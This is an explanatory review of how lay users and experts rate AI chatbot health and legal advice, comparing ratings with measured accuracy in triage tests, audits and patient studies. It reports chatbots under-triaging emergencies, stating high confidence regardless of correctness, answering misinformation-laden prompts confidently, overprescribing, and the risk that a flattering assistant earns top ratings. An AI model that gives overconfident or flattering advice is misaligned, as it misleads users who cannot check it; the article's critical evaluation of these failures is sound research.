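# How people rate AI health and legal advice, how accurate it is, and what follows from it

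## Four things that can be measured: the answer, the rating, the decision and the outcome

Many people now ask AI chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini questions they would once have taken to a doctor, a lawyer or a financial adviser. Most of these users like the answers they get, but this doesn't establish that the answers are correct, or that people make better decisions or fare better after reading them.

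The best figures on use come from American health surveys. In a poll of 1,343 US adults in February and March 2026, KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, found that 32% had used an AI chatbot for health information or advice in the past year. More people used health professionals (80%) and search engines (68%), but many search engines now show AI-written summaries, so the 32% probably understates how many people read AI-generated health information. In May, KFF (2026) found that 29% of adults said they used AI tools for health information at least monthly, up from 17% two years earlier. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, published by Pew Research Center in June, reports that 34% ever use chatbots for health. *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits* (Raynes and Maese, Gallup) reports a lower figure, 25%, from a survey of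 more than 5,500 adults in late 2025. The three organisations worded their questions differently, so differences between their figures don't show a trend, but together they suggest that roughly a quarter to a third of American adults use AI for health information.

The nearest equivalent for legal questions is a British survey of 3,287 people, reported in *What AI Chatbots Can Teach Us About Unmet Legal Needs*. The charity JUSTICE ran it with the Administrative Fairness Lab in December 2025 and January 2026. Of the 1,428 people who had had a legal dispute in the past two years, 233 (16.3%) had asked a chatbot about it. Among 18- to 24-year-olds with a dispute, the share was 26%. These are shares of people with a legal problem, whereas the health figures are shares of all adults. As a share of everyone surveyed, the 16.3% becomes about 7%. JUSTICE recruited through Prolific, an online panel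 whose members are probably more at ease with software than the average person.

### One headache, four measurements

In KFF's March poll, 16% of all adults said they had used AI in the past year to help decide whether to see a doctor. This use matters more for safety than most other uses of chatbots. Choosing how urgently to seek care, and from whom, is called triage (some researchers call the choice a disposition). The options range from self-care at home to calling an ambulance.

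Doctors call a severe headache a thunderclap headache when the pain goes from nothing to its worst within seconds or minutes. They fear that the cause is a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain. According to the clinical review *Other primary headaches*, the informative sign is how fast the pain comes on, not how severe it is. A lay user, someone without professional training in the field, has no particular reason to know this. Riddle (2026), in *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn*, describes two participants in an Oxford trial who put the same life-threatening headache to a chatbot in slightly different words. One wrote of "the worst headache I've ever had" and was advised to go to the emergency room immediately. The other left that phrase out and was advised to take aspirin and stay home.

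Suppose the second participant were a real patient who found the reply clear and kind, gave it a thumbs up and stayed home. A researcher could measure four things about this episode.

Answer accuracy is whether the model's text is correct, as judged by experts or against a reference answer. Here the answer was wrong, because the person needed emergency care. But an expert who saw only the typed message might pass the reply as sensible advice for an ordinary headache, or might fail it for not asking how fast the pain came on. *CARE-BENCH* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026), a test of chatbot triage, allows for this by including cases where the correct action is to ask for more information before recommending anything. A score for answer accuracy therefore depends partly on whether the expert judges the reply against the message or against the patient's actual condition.

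The approval rating measures whether users say, at the time, that the answer or the assistant was helpful, trustworthy or empathetic, or that they would recommend it. In the headache case, the rating was high.

Decision accuracy is whether the user names the right problem or chooses the right course of action after getting the advice. Here the user made the wrong choice, staying home, because the answer was wrong. But people also ignore correct advice, and sometimes they override bad advice, for example because a spouse insists on driving them to hospital.

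The outcome is what happens to the user later, whether to their health, money or legal position. Luck plays a large part in it. *Sudden severe headache in the emergency department*, by Sjulstad, Brekke and colleagues, reviewed the records of 588 patients who arrived at a Norwegian hospital with this kind of headache. It found that 9.9% had a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain, and that more than half left with no diagnosis more specific than headache. If the same rate held for people who stayed home on a chatbot's advice (it may well be lower), about 90 in every 100 would have no bleed. Most of them would recover and, reasonably, remember the advice as good. Staying home was still the wrong decision, because a one-in-ten chance of a condition that often kills is ample reason to go to hospital. One person's outcome is therefore very weak evidence about the advice, and a researcher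 needs a great many outcomes to detect the harm.

Partly for this reason, experimenters often use vignettes, written cases that participants treat as their own, instead of real illnesses. They score each participant's decision against a gold standard, the answer that experts fixed in advance. Choosing less urgent care than the gold standard is under-triage, and choosing more urgent care is over-triage. Under-triage is more frightening, but Hua and colleagues point out that over-triage adds avoidable demand to emergency departments, where crowding is associated with delays and worse results for patients. Vignettes let a researcher give the same case to hundreds of people and know the right answer every time. But nobody in the study is ill, so there is no outcome to measure.

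A decision score also needs a comparison. If 45% of chatbot users choose correctly, that could be a good or bad result, depending on how many people choose correctly without the chatbot. To find out, researchers assign some participants to a control group, which uses either no chatbot or their usual sources, such as a search engine.

### Why the person who asks cannot check the reply

People who ask for advice usually lack the knowledge they would need to check it. Economists call services like this credence goods. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) defines them as goods and services where an expert knows more than the consumer about the quality the consumer needs, and credits the idea to Darby and Karni (1973). After a repair, for example, a car owner can tell whether the car runs, but not whether a cheaper repair would have been enough. *Credence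 goods in the literature* (Balafoutas and Kerschbamer, 2020) puts doctors, lawyers and financial advisers in the same class as mechanics, and notes that the client often cannot verify the quality of the service even afterwards.

Advice from a chatbot fits this description well. A person who goes to the emergency room on a chatbot's advice and has a clean scan goes home relieved, and never learns whether more careful questions would have made the trip unnecessary. A tenant who settles for half the deposit because a chatbot called the claim weak doesn't find out what a court would have awarded. Someone who picks the wrong pension fund may find out in thirty years, or never work out which decision was to blame.

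Balafoutas and Kerschbamer describe a field experiment in which a patient who needed no dental treatment visited 180 Swiss dentists, and 50 of them recommended treatment anyway. An ordinary patient would have visited one dentist and had no way to tell an honest recommendation from a needless one. The researchers could tell only because they knew beforehand that the teeth were fine, and this knowledge was their gold standard.

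The analogy is limited because most work on credence goods is about fraud by sellers who profit from the wrong treatment, whereas a chatbot earns nothing from the treatment it recommends. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025) extends the theory to AI experts, and predicts that consumers will expect no under-treatment if they can see that the expert maximises the combined payoff of both sides. But Dulleck and Kerschbamer's basic model assumes that the expert's diagnosis is always correct and that only the expert's honesty is in doubt. A chatbot's diagnosis may be wrong, and the developer's good intentions don't help the user notice the error.

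In KFF's May poll, 56% of adults, and 69% of those who used AI for health at least monthly, said they were confident they could tell true from false health information from a chatbot, but KFF did not test whether they could. Approval is widespread but rather lukewarm. Of people who had asked about their physical health, 92% were at least somewhat satisfied with the quality of the responses, but only 19% were very satisfied. Among Pew's health users, 47% called the information extremely or very helpful and 48% called it somewhat helpful. In Gallup's survey, just 4% of recent users strongly trusted the accuracy of the information. These are all approval ratings, and none of the pollsters scored the answers people had received. JUSTICE also leaves the quality of the replies and their outcomes to future research.

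### Three claims that need three kinds of study

People who say that users like bad advice may mean any of three things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

They may mean that more accurate answers do not get higher ratings. To test this, a researcher collects many answers, has experts score each one for accuracy and lay users rate it, and computes the correlation. The test needs no control group, but the answers must vary in accuracy. If 97 of 100 are correct, the correlation will probably be weak even if the raters are good at spotting errors. A correlation near zero across a good mix of right and wrong answers would mean that a high rating does not indicate whether the advice was sound.

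A different claim is that people who use a chatbot give higher ratings than people who don't, but don't make better decisions or have better outcomes. Testing this requires a randomised trial with a control group, in which the researcher records both ratings and decisions for everyone. The control group needs something to rate, such as the search results it used. Ratings and decisions are on different scales, so the researcher converts each into an effect size, which is the chatbot group's mean minus the control group's mean, divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of individual scores within a group).

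In an invented example, a researcher assigns 100 people to a chatbot and 100 to a search engine. Each person decides what to do in ten vignettes, then rates their trust in the advice on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Measure | Chatbot mean | Control mean | Standard deviation | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust rating (1 to 7) | 5.6 | 4.8 | 1.0 | +0.80 |
| Correct decisions (out of 10) | 5.1 | 5.2 | 2.0 | −0.05 |

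Trust is up by 0.8 standard deviations, while the estimated effect on decisions is close to zero. With 100 people in each group, the margin of error on the decision effect is about 0.28 either way, so the true effect could be anywhere from −0.33 to +0.23. The upper end would mean about one extra correct decision in every twenty, a worthwhile benefit. Showing that decisions did not improve takes a far larger trial than showing that ratings rose. With 1,000 people in each group, the margin shrinks to about 0.09.

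The strongest claim is that people give the worse option higher ratings. To establish this, a researcher has to compare at least two options, such as a warm version of a chatbot and a plain one, and find that the warm version gets higher ratings but produces worse answers, decisions or outcomes, with both differences larger than the margin of error. A trial that finds no difference in decisions isn't enough. This claim matters most to anyone who uses ratings to choose or train assistants, because if it is true, following the ratings leads them to the worse product.

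Even if more accurate answers always got higher ratings, a chatbot could fail to improve decisions, for instance because users leave out the symptom that matters or don't act on what they read. Decisions could also improve when ratings are random, if the answers are good and people follow them. And the highest-rated assistant of fifty could be a poor one that flatters its users, even if better assistants tend to get higher ratings.

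### Lay raters and clinician raters

All three claims are about lay users, but much of the best-known evidence on ratings is not. The meta-analysis *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* finds that chatbots outscore physicians on expressed empathy by about one standard deviation, a very large difference, but it pools ratings by patients, clinicians and third parties. It also cites the most famous result in the field, from Ayers and colleagues in 2023, in which health professionals rated 78.5% of ChatGPT's answers good or very good, against 22.1% of the physicians' answers. Because clinicians can check the content of an answer, their quality ratings partly measure its accuracy and are not direct evidence of what patients would think of it.

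Sometimes the two kinds of rater agree. *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?* repeated the comparison with a large sample of online participants, who also rated the chatbot's replies higher for quality and empathy. In *Ability of ChatGPT to Replace Doctors in Patient Education*, a study of questions about inflammatory bowel disease, the two groups disagreed. Physicians rated the doctors' answers as more accurate, while patients rated ChatGPT's as slightly more accurate. Patients preferred the doctors' answers for empathy, and physicians saw no difference.

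Lay raters do not always favour the chatbot. In *Application of AI Chatbot in Responding to Asynchronous Text-Based Messages From Patients*, a panel of patients rated replies to messages from people with cancer. They found the physicians and the chatbot about equally trustworthy on general patient education. On medical decisions, they called the physicians' replies "mostly trustworthy" in 50% of ratings and the chatbot's in 12%.

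## How accurate medical answers are when the model is tested without a lay user

Published accuracy figures for medical chatbots range from under 20% to 100%. Much of this variation comes from how researchers set up the test, since the same model can score near the top on one kind of task and near the bottom on another.

Researchers mostly use four methods. The first is to give the model exam questions. The second, called an audit, is to have experts grade its free-text answers. The third is to give it triage vignettes and compare its recommendations with the gold standard. The fourth is to have it consulted by a standardised patient, a healthy person trained to present a scripted illness and answer follow-up questions from the script.

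### Exams and complete cases

Chatbots score 84–90% on tests of medical knowledge but 45–69% on tests modelled on medical practice, according to figures cited by Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues in the peer review file of *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026). In an exam question, someone has already selected the relevant facts and included all those needed to answer it.

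Between January and December 2025, researchers at Mass General Brigham, an American hospital group, gave 21 models 29 standard cases, revealing the facts of each case in stages. Medical students scored the answers at each stage against a reference manual. Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses* reports that every model named the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time. But more than 80% of the time, every model failed to produce an adequate differential diagnosis, the list of conditions that could explain the symptoms so far.

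How bad these results are depends on how complete a list had to be to pass. The researchers also switched off web search and reasoning, which probably held back newer models such as GPT-5. However, the same models managed the final diagnosis under those restrictions. Someone with a new symptom is at the start of a case, where the models did badly.

### An audit designed to find errors

Exam scores also don't measure the quality of the long replies that people read. For an audit published in *BMJ Open*, researchers asked five chatbots (ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek) 50 questions each, using versions from February 2025. They judged 49.6% of the 250 answers problematic, meaning that a lay user who followed the answer without professional guidance could plausibly choose an ineffective treatment or come to harm. Telegraph India reports that 30% of all answers were somewhat problematic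 and 19.6% were highly problematic.

This figure doesn't measure how often ordinary health questions get bad answers, because the researchers chose fields where misinformation is common and wrote prompts to push the models towards bad advice. The audit is better evidence of what happens when someone already has a false claim in mind. For such a person, the most worrying finding may be that the chatbots consistently answered with confidence and few caveats, so users couldn't tell a bad answer by its tone. The chatbots did best on cancer and vaccines, and worst on stem cells, athletic performance and nutrition.

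### The ChatGPT Health triage test

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of ChatGPT for health questions, on 7 January 2026. Two days later, Ramaswamy and colleagues at Mount Sinai in New York began testing it. They wrote two versions of each of 30 scenarios, one with only symptoms and history and one that added vital signs, examination findings or laboratory results. They ran each of the 60 versions under 16 conditions, which produced 960 responses. The conditions varied the patient's race and gender, whether someone close to the patient played down the symptoms, and whether the patient faced a barrier to getting care.

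Three physicians used clinical guidelines to set the correct answers. For half the vignettes, they accepted either of two neighbouring levels of urgency. The main results come from the other half, where only one level was correct.

| Correct action | Scenarios | Responses | Correct | Under-triaged | Over-triaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 4 | 128 | 35.2% | – | 64.8% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 4 | 128 | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
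| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 5 | 160 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| Go to the emergency department | 2 | 64 | 48.4% | 51.6% | – |

Mount Sinai's press release, *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), described the last row as under-triage of more than half of the cases that needed emergency care. That is 33 of 64 responses, which cover only two illnesses: an asthma attack that persists despite repeated use of an inhaler, and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. The supplement to *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* shows that the chatbot under-triaged the asthma in 28 of 32 responses and the ketoacidosis in 5 of 32. In the asthma responses, it often noted that the patient could still speak in full sentences, then recommended seeing a doctor within 24–48 hours.

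During peer review, the team added four textbook emergencies: stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a tear in the aorta. ChatGPT Health recommended the emergency department in all 128 responses to these cases. Across all six illnesses, under-triage falls to 17% (33 of 192). Neither 52% nor 17% is an estimate of how often the product misses emergencies in general, because the rate depends heavily on which illnesses the testers pick. One referee noted that the 16 test conditions barely changed most answers, so the 960 responses amount to far fewer independent tests. There is good support for a narrower finding, that in January 2026 the product repeatedly said a person with a dangerous asthma attack could wait a day or two.

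The over-triage figure also needs careful interpretation. ChatGPT Health over-triaged 34.4% of the home-care vignettes that included test results and 95.3% of those that gave only symptoms and history, which is all that most people have. But one of the four home-care scenarios describes a young adult with bright red rectal bleeding. ChatGPT Health advised something more urgent than monitoring at home in 31 of 32 responses to that scenario, and plenty of cautious doctors might do the same.

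Some irrelevant details changed the chatbot's behaviour. In the vignettes with two acceptable triage levels, its recommendation shifted in 13.3% of responses when someone had played down the symptoms, against 3.3% otherwise. A message pointing to crisis support appeared in all 16 responses to a suicidal patient who had identified a method, but in none of the 16 where the same patient's message also contained laboratory values. The chatbot's stated confidence did not indicate whether it was right, averaging 79% on correct triage decisions and 76% on wrong ones.

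### The dispute over the answer format

Each prompt in the Mount Sinai test told ChatGPT Health to choose one letter from A to D, use only the information in the message, and choose even if it would normally ask questions first. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, object that people don't use chatbots this way. They ran two studies to find out how much of the error rate came from the format.

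In the first study, the researchers tested five models on 17 scenarios they had written. Accuracy rose from 63.6% with the exam-style prompt to 70.1% with patient-style messages and free-text answers. The difference was much larger for some models in the asthma case. With the same clinical content, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 of 25 runs when it had to pick a letter and in all 25 when it could write freely. Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 0 to 25. Two Claude models recommended emergency care in every run with either format.

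The second study weakens what would otherwise look like a strong case that the format produced the failures. The team ran the original 60 vignettes through six models, which did better with the original prompt, reversing the earlier result. The models chose an acceptable level in 81.8% of responses to that prompt, and in 78.7% when the same facts came in a patient's words and the models answered freely. On the four vignettes behind the 52% figure, the under-triage rate was 17% with the original prompt and 50% with free text.

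This is partly because the scale has no option between "within 24–48 hours" and "emergency department now". Every free-text answer that counted as under-triage had advised care the same day, and the language models that graded the answers chose "within 24–48 hours". Whether "get seen today" is dangerous advice for someone with worsening asthma depends on whether they leave the house at once or ring for an afternoon appointment, which a single-turn test can't show. Also, 60% of the free-text answers made the level of urgency depend on something the patient was asked to check or report, and no patient was there to reply.

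The critics' own replication does not support the simple claim that forced letters caused the failures, as they acknowledge. But they are right about the weaker claim that, with so few emergency cases, the measured error rate can change by tens of percentage points depending on the format and the grading. They did not test ChatGPT Health, which was unavailable in their region. According to the Mount Sinai team's log, ChatGPT Health ran on gpt-5-mini, a smaller model than most of those in the replication, so better models may explain part of the lower error rate on the original prompt.

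A referee had raised the format objection before publication. Ramaswamy and colleagues replied that fixed letters make the scoring reproducible, and acknowledged that they had not tried any other wording. They also argued that tidy, complete vignettes are the best case, so real performance is unlikely to be better. Real patients do leave things out, but a chatbot can ask them questions, so this argument is only partly convincing. According to Pulse Today, OpenAI responded that the study did not reflect typical use and that the company continuously updates the model.

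### Newer models and psychiatric emergencies

A larger test of more recent models found far less under-triage. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 chatbots, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 112 psychiatric vignettes, mostly in March 2026. The chatbots under-triaged 23 of 415 emergencies, or 5.5% (confidence interval 1.8% to 15.9%). In all 23, they recommended an assessment within 24–48 hours. Across all levels of urgency, 97.1% of errors were over-triage.

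The chatbots did worst on cases that needed an assessment within a week, where they were right 19.6% of the time. ChatGPT Health had done best on the closest category in its test, cases that needed a doctor within weeks. The illnesses, models and scales all differ, so it is hard to say at which levels of urgency chatbots are generally weak. The gold standard is also less reliable than it looks. When Weilnhammer and colleagues asked 50 clinicians to rate the vignettes, two clinicians rating the same one agreed only 63.1% of the time.

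Newer versions did not reliably do better either. In four comparisons of models from the same family, overall accuracy changed by −5.4, −2.7, +6.8 and +25.0 percentage points from the older model to the newer one. Stated confidence was useless as a guide to accuracy here too, because the chatbots reported high confidence in 95.6% of their ratings, including all 23 missed emergencies.

### Correct facts, unclear next step

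In June 2026, OpenAI claimed in *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* that GPT-5.5 Instant was better at recognising when urgent care may be needed and at asking for relevant context. CARE-BENCH, from August 2026, gives outside figures for the related GPT-5.5, and for Claude Opus 4.7 and nine other models.

Hua and colleagues built the test by splitting 500 cases into stages. At each stage, the model receives only what the patient has disclosed so far and writes a reply in its own words. A grader then classifies the immediate action the reply recommends as providing more information, managing at home, seeing a clinician, or getting urgent care. The 11 models communicated the right action in 33% to 52% of 269 test stages. Adding a short instruction to be brief, safe and action-oriented raised the range to 46% to 64%.

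One of their examples shows what an ordinary accuracy score can miss. On 20 May 2026 they told ChatGPT-5.5 that they felt dizzy and asked what to do. The reply first advised them to sit or lie down and sip water. It then said to call 911 if the dizziness was new or severe, or came with any of a long list of other signs. Next it covered common causes, and it ended with the questions that would show which advice applied. An expert checking the facts would probably pass this answer, but a dizzy person would still have to work out whether to lie down, call an ambulance or answer the questions.

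When asking for more information was the right action, the models did so in only 19.0% of replies, or 33.5% with the added instruction. They more often recommended a non-urgent visit to a clinician. There is still a case for a long answer that lists danger signs, since the user may never write back and the list might be the only warning they get.

The added instruction also reduced how often GPT-5.5 failed to recommend urgent care, from 15.7% to 9.8% of the cases that needed it. But its rate of recommending professional care too early or unnecessarily rose from 43.1% to 56.9%.

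These scores are less precise than they look. GPT-5.5 both helped construct the cases and graded the replies. Two human reviewers checked 120 of its classifications; one agreed with 95% and the other with 85%. A limit of roughly 225 words per reply may have affected about 9% of the outputs, which disadvantages models that put their recommendation last.

### Scripted patients in China

Standardised patients can answer a chatbot's questions, so they test whether it asks the right ones. In *Quality, Safety, and Disparities of AI Chatbots in Managing Chronic Diseases*, Si, Meng and colleagues (2025) trained two people to present unstable angina (chest pain from a poor blood supply to the heart) and asthma. They held 384 consultations with ERNIE Bot 3.5, a chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu, between December 2023 and April 2024.

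ERNIE Bot gave a correct diagnosis in 77.3% of consultations when any of the diagnoses it offered could count, and in 55.5% when only its first one did. It prescribed a correct drug in 94.3% of consultations, but it also prescribed an unnecessary or potentially harmful drug in 57.8% and requested unnecessary tests in 91.9%. It covered only 14.5% of the items on a standard checklist for the scripted illnesses. For the same illnesses, it prescribed an average of 4.45 drugs to patients who described themselves as well off and 3.73 to those who said they were poor.

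A follow-up field experiment, *Patient-Facing AI Chatbots vs Primary Care Physicians*, compared two later models with physicians in Henan province. The physicians diagnosed the scripted illness correctly in 30.6% of visits, against 94.0% for ChatGPT-4o and 99.2% for DeepSeek R1. When only the first diagnosis counted, the chatbots scored 76.2% and 87.5%. The physicians did especially poorly on asthma, which they identified in fewer than 5% of visits, so the chatbots' advantage may be smaller in places with stronger primary care.

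The chatbots also overprescribed. The physicians prescribed an inappropriate drug in 23.4% of visits, and in a re-analysis of most of the consultations the chatbots' rates were 39 and 47 percentage points higher. The chatbots scored about 0.7 to 0.8 points higher than the physicians on a four-point scale of patient-centred communication. In this study, the consultations that seemed more patient-centred produced more correct diagnoses but also more inappropriate prescriptions.

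### What a lay user would change

In all these tests, someone other than a lay user decided what to tell the model. The messages in the psychiatric test had a median length of 564 words and were written to include every clinical fact needed for the right answer. The standardised patients had memorised scripts that senior clinicians had checked. Real patients, like the second participant in the headache example, may leave out the detail that would change the advice.

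The tests also leave out whether the user follows the reply, so a model-only score cannot show whether users' decisions would be more or less accurate than the model's answers. According to Ranji's summary of the Oxford trial in *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, the model gave accurate diagnoses and triage advice on its own, but accuracy fell sharply when real people supplied the information.

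## How lay people rate medical answers they cannot check

If lay people could sense which medical answers were sound without the knowledge to check them, their ratings would be a cheaper substitute for expert grading. Several teams have tested this by showing them answers whose quality the researchers already knew.

### Inaccurate answers rated level with a doctor's

The best-known test comes from Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*. They had GPT-3, a model older than ChatGPT, answer medical questions that doctors had already answered on an online health platform. Physicians sorted the model's answers into high and low accuracy, and 300 people without medical expertise judged the answers in three experiments.

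In the first experiment, participants guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer. They were right about half the time, which is no better than chance. In the second, they didn't know the source, and rated how valid, trustworthy and complete each answer was and whether they would follow it. The third added labels that named a source.

*People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (preprint, 2024) reports that the model's high-accuracy answers scored significantly above the doctors' answers on most measures. The low-accuracy answers scored slightly above the doctors' on every measure, but the differences were not statistically significant. Participants said they were quite willing to follow the low-accuracy advice, some of which was potentially harmful.

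These readers rated inaccurate AI answers about the same as doctors' answers. This does not show that they preferred worse advice, or that accuracy had no effect on their ratings. Only the accurate AI answers were rated significantly higher than the doctors', so readers may have noticed some difference. But this is weak evidence, because two differences of almost the same size can fall on opposite sides of the threshold for significance.

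The physicians sorted the model's answers by accuracy rather than inserting errors into good ones. The low-accuracy answers therefore probably came from harder questions, and may have differed from the accurate ones in other ways. An experiment that changed only the facts in an answer would better test whether readers can spot a mistake.

The doctors' answers are a bigger limitation than the model's age. A newer model would give fewer bad answers, but readers have no more medical knowledge now than they had then, and there is no obvious reason why its mistakes would be easier to spot. A doctor replying to a stranger on a website has little reason to be thorough, and readers may have rated these answers lower for being brief. The study tested only whether the AI's answers were as good as a doctor's forum post, which is a lower standard than a doctor's advice. Participants also rated answers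 to other people's questions, so nobody had to act on the advice they said they would follow.

### What patients prefer when they do the rating

The claim that patients prefer chatbots to doctors often comes from a 2023 study by Ayers and colleagues in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, which started much of this research, but its raters were health professionals, not patients. They compared answers from ChatGPT and physicians to 195 questions on a public forum. They preferred ChatGPT's answer in 78.6% of evaluations and called 45.1% of its answers empathetic, against 4.6% of the physicians'. Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues (2025), in *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, point out that these raters did not check factual accuracy. ChatGPT's answers were also longer, averaging 211 words against the physicians' 52.

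Later studies asked patients themselves. In *Doctor ChatGPT, Can You Help Me?* (Armbruster, Bussmann and colleagues, 2024), 64 patients rated answers to 100 questions from a public website without knowing who had written them. On five-point scales, they gave ChatGPT's answers 4.18 for empathy and 4.04 for usefulness, against 2.70 and 2.98 for the physicians' answers. The patients' preference was reasonable in this case, because physicians who rated the same answers also scored ChatGPT higher for correctness (4.51 against 3.55) and found fewer harmful suggestions in its answers.

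However, the patients could not identify the few ChatGPT answers that the physicians considered potentially harmful, and rated those highly too. Being able to tell which source is better overall is useful for choosing between a chatbot and a web forum, but people with that ability may still fail to notice when a particular answer is bad.

*Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* finds that chatbot answers were rated about one standard deviation more empathetic than physicians' answers (confidence interval 0.44 to 1.60), but this is an average of only four studies with 2,604 evaluations in total. If ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen chatbot answer would be rated more empathetic than a randomly chosen physician's answer about 76% of the time.

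The studies in that average had very different results. In Armbruster's study, ChatGPT's lead on empathy was 1.48 points on a scale from 1 to 5, or 37% of the range. In a study by Maida and colleagues, 1,133 people with multiple sclerosis rated answers on a scale from 10 to 50, and ChatGPT's lead was 1.38 points, about 3% of the range. The reviewers found high inconsistency between the studies (an I² of 73%, meaning that chance doesn't explain most of the variation in their results). They also warn that some studies treated many ratings of the same question, or by the same person, as independent, which makes results look more precise than they are.

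Only two studies measured satisfaction, so the reviewers could not pool the results. In one, by Kim and colleagues, laypeople rated replies to real patient messages and were more satisfied with the chatbot's (3.96 against 3.05 out of 5). In the other, the multiple sclerosis study, patients found ChatGPT slightly more empathetic, but their satisfaction with the two sets of answers did not differ significantly.

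ChatGPT did not always score higher than physicians for empathy either. In the study of questions about inflammatory bowel disease, ChatGPT averaged 3.98 out of 5 and the physicians 3.95. On excerpts from consultations with several turns, evaluators rated ChatGPT as less empathetic and worse overall. Nearly all the other studies used a single question and a single reply, whereas people who use chatbots at home can keep talking. In a study by He and colleagues of answers to questions about autism in China, evaluators preferred the physicians' answers in 46.9% of cases and ChatGPT's in 34.9%. The physicians' answers scored slightly higher for usefulness, although ChatGPT's scored higher for empathy.

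### What changes when people know it is an AI

In most of these comparisons, the raters did not know which answers came from a chatbot, but real users do. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (Reis, Reis and Kunde, 2024), participants all read the same text and only the stated author changed, which isolated the effect of that knowledge.

Two studies used four short exchanges about quitting smoking, a colonoscopy, agoraphobia and acid reflux. ChatGPT drafted the replies, and a physician edited and checked them. Participants read that the advice came from a human physician, an AI, or both. The first study had 1,050 participants from about 60 countries, and the second had 1,230, chosen to match the UK population.

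In the first study, advice labeled as coming from an AI scored 0.28 standard deviations lower for reliability and 0.27 lower for empathy than the same advice labeled as coming from a physician. The second study had similar results, and its participants were also less willing to follow the advice if they thought an AI was involved. Advice labeled "human + AI" scored about as low as advice labeled AI. The label did not affect how easy people found the text to understand.

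These effects are small. A gap of 0.28 standard deviations means that a random rating of the physician-labelled advice would be higher than a random rating of the AI-labelled advice about 58% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect. Participants could also save a link to the platform that had supposedly produced the advice, and the label had no detectable effect on whether they did. About 19% saved it when the platform offered a human doctor, 19% when it offered an AI and 23% when it offered both. Saving a link is a much smaller step than taking medical advice, but the result suggests that people can rate AI advice lower and still be curious about it.

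Similarly, in the third experiment by Shekar and colleagues, participants trusted the model's accurate answers more when told a doctor had given them.

The blinded and labelled results are consistent. Buhr, Blaikie and colleagues (2026), in *Patients' perception towards large language models in otorhinolaryngology, head and neck surgery*, explain the difference in the same way: people rate AI text as highly as a doctor's when they can't see the source, and rate it lower when they can. If the label penalty of about 0.3 could simply be subtracted from the pooled empathy advantage of about 1.0, a chatbot would keep most of its lead after people learned what it was. This estimate is rough, since the two figures come from different texts and different people. But it agrees with four experiments by Ovsyannikova and colleagues, described in the meta-analysis, whose 556 participants found an AI's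 supportive messages more compassionate than those of expert human counsellors, even when they knew the source.

People are much more negative when asked about AI in general. Buhr and colleagues surveyed 123 ear, nose and throat patients at a German hospital in late 2025. On a six-point scale, the patients' median confidence was 2 in recommendations from a language model alone and 5 in recommendations from doctors. Doctors who used a language model also got 5, which seems to conflict with Reis and colleagues' findings. The wording may explain the difference if patients care mostly about whether the doctor or the AI is in charge. The German patients were asked about a doctor who has help from an AI, while the "human + AI" label in the second Reis study described a chatbot whose answers a doctor revises.

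Neither kind of experiment quite matches how people use ChatGPT at home. These users know the source, as participants in the labelled studies did, but they have also chosen it. In the AI-label group, participants who saw more promise in AI rated the advice higher, so the penalty is probably smaller among people who already use chatbots for health questions. Home users also usually have no doctor's answer to compare with the chatbot's.

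### When lay people and experts judge the same answer

In the label experiments, every group read the same words, so the accuracy was the same, but the reliability ratings differed between groups. These ratings partly reflect people's opinion of the source, which is a problem for anyone who wants to use lay ratings to measure quality.

In *Medical Misinformation in AI-Assisted Self-Diagnosis*, Zada, Tam and colleagues (2025) had experts and non-experts judge the same ChatGPT answers to medical questions. According to Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, both groups judged 31% of the 94 answers correct, and they agreed 34% of the time. Both groups therefore accepted about 29 answers and agreed on about 32, so they both rejected only about three.

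Agreement of 34% is lower than the 50% two people would reach if they labelled answers right or wrong by tossing coins. The figure probably reflects a strict rule for counting agreement, such as requiring several assessors to concur, as well as real disagreement, so it is a poor estimate of how often one patient and one doctor would differ. It also doesn't show which group was more lenient, which is the important question for safety.

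In a much smaller study, *ChatGPT as a Source for Patient Information on Patellofemoral Surgery*, non-specialists rated ChatGPT's answers about surgery on the kneecap joint higher than specialists did. The four specialists gave an average of 29.3 points per answer, and the 13 other raters gave 35.3. With so few raters, the exact gap means little. Seven of the 13 were doctors from other fields, and their scores were almost the same as those of the six lay people. If that holds more widely, a medical degree isn't enough to judge an answer well, and the rater has to know the particular subject. It would then matter whether the clinicians used as the gold standard in other studies were specialists in the subject.

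Krichevsky and colleagues used raters who, unlike lay people, knew the subject. The three raters compared physicians' and ChatGPT's answers to 70 questions about medicines that hospital staff had sent to a drug information service in Hannover. They preferred the physicians' answers in 97% to 100% of cases. They found factual errors in 33% to 56% of ChatGPT's answers and in 6% to 17% of the physicians'. One ChatGPT answer described Actrapid, a brand of insulin, as a painkiller.

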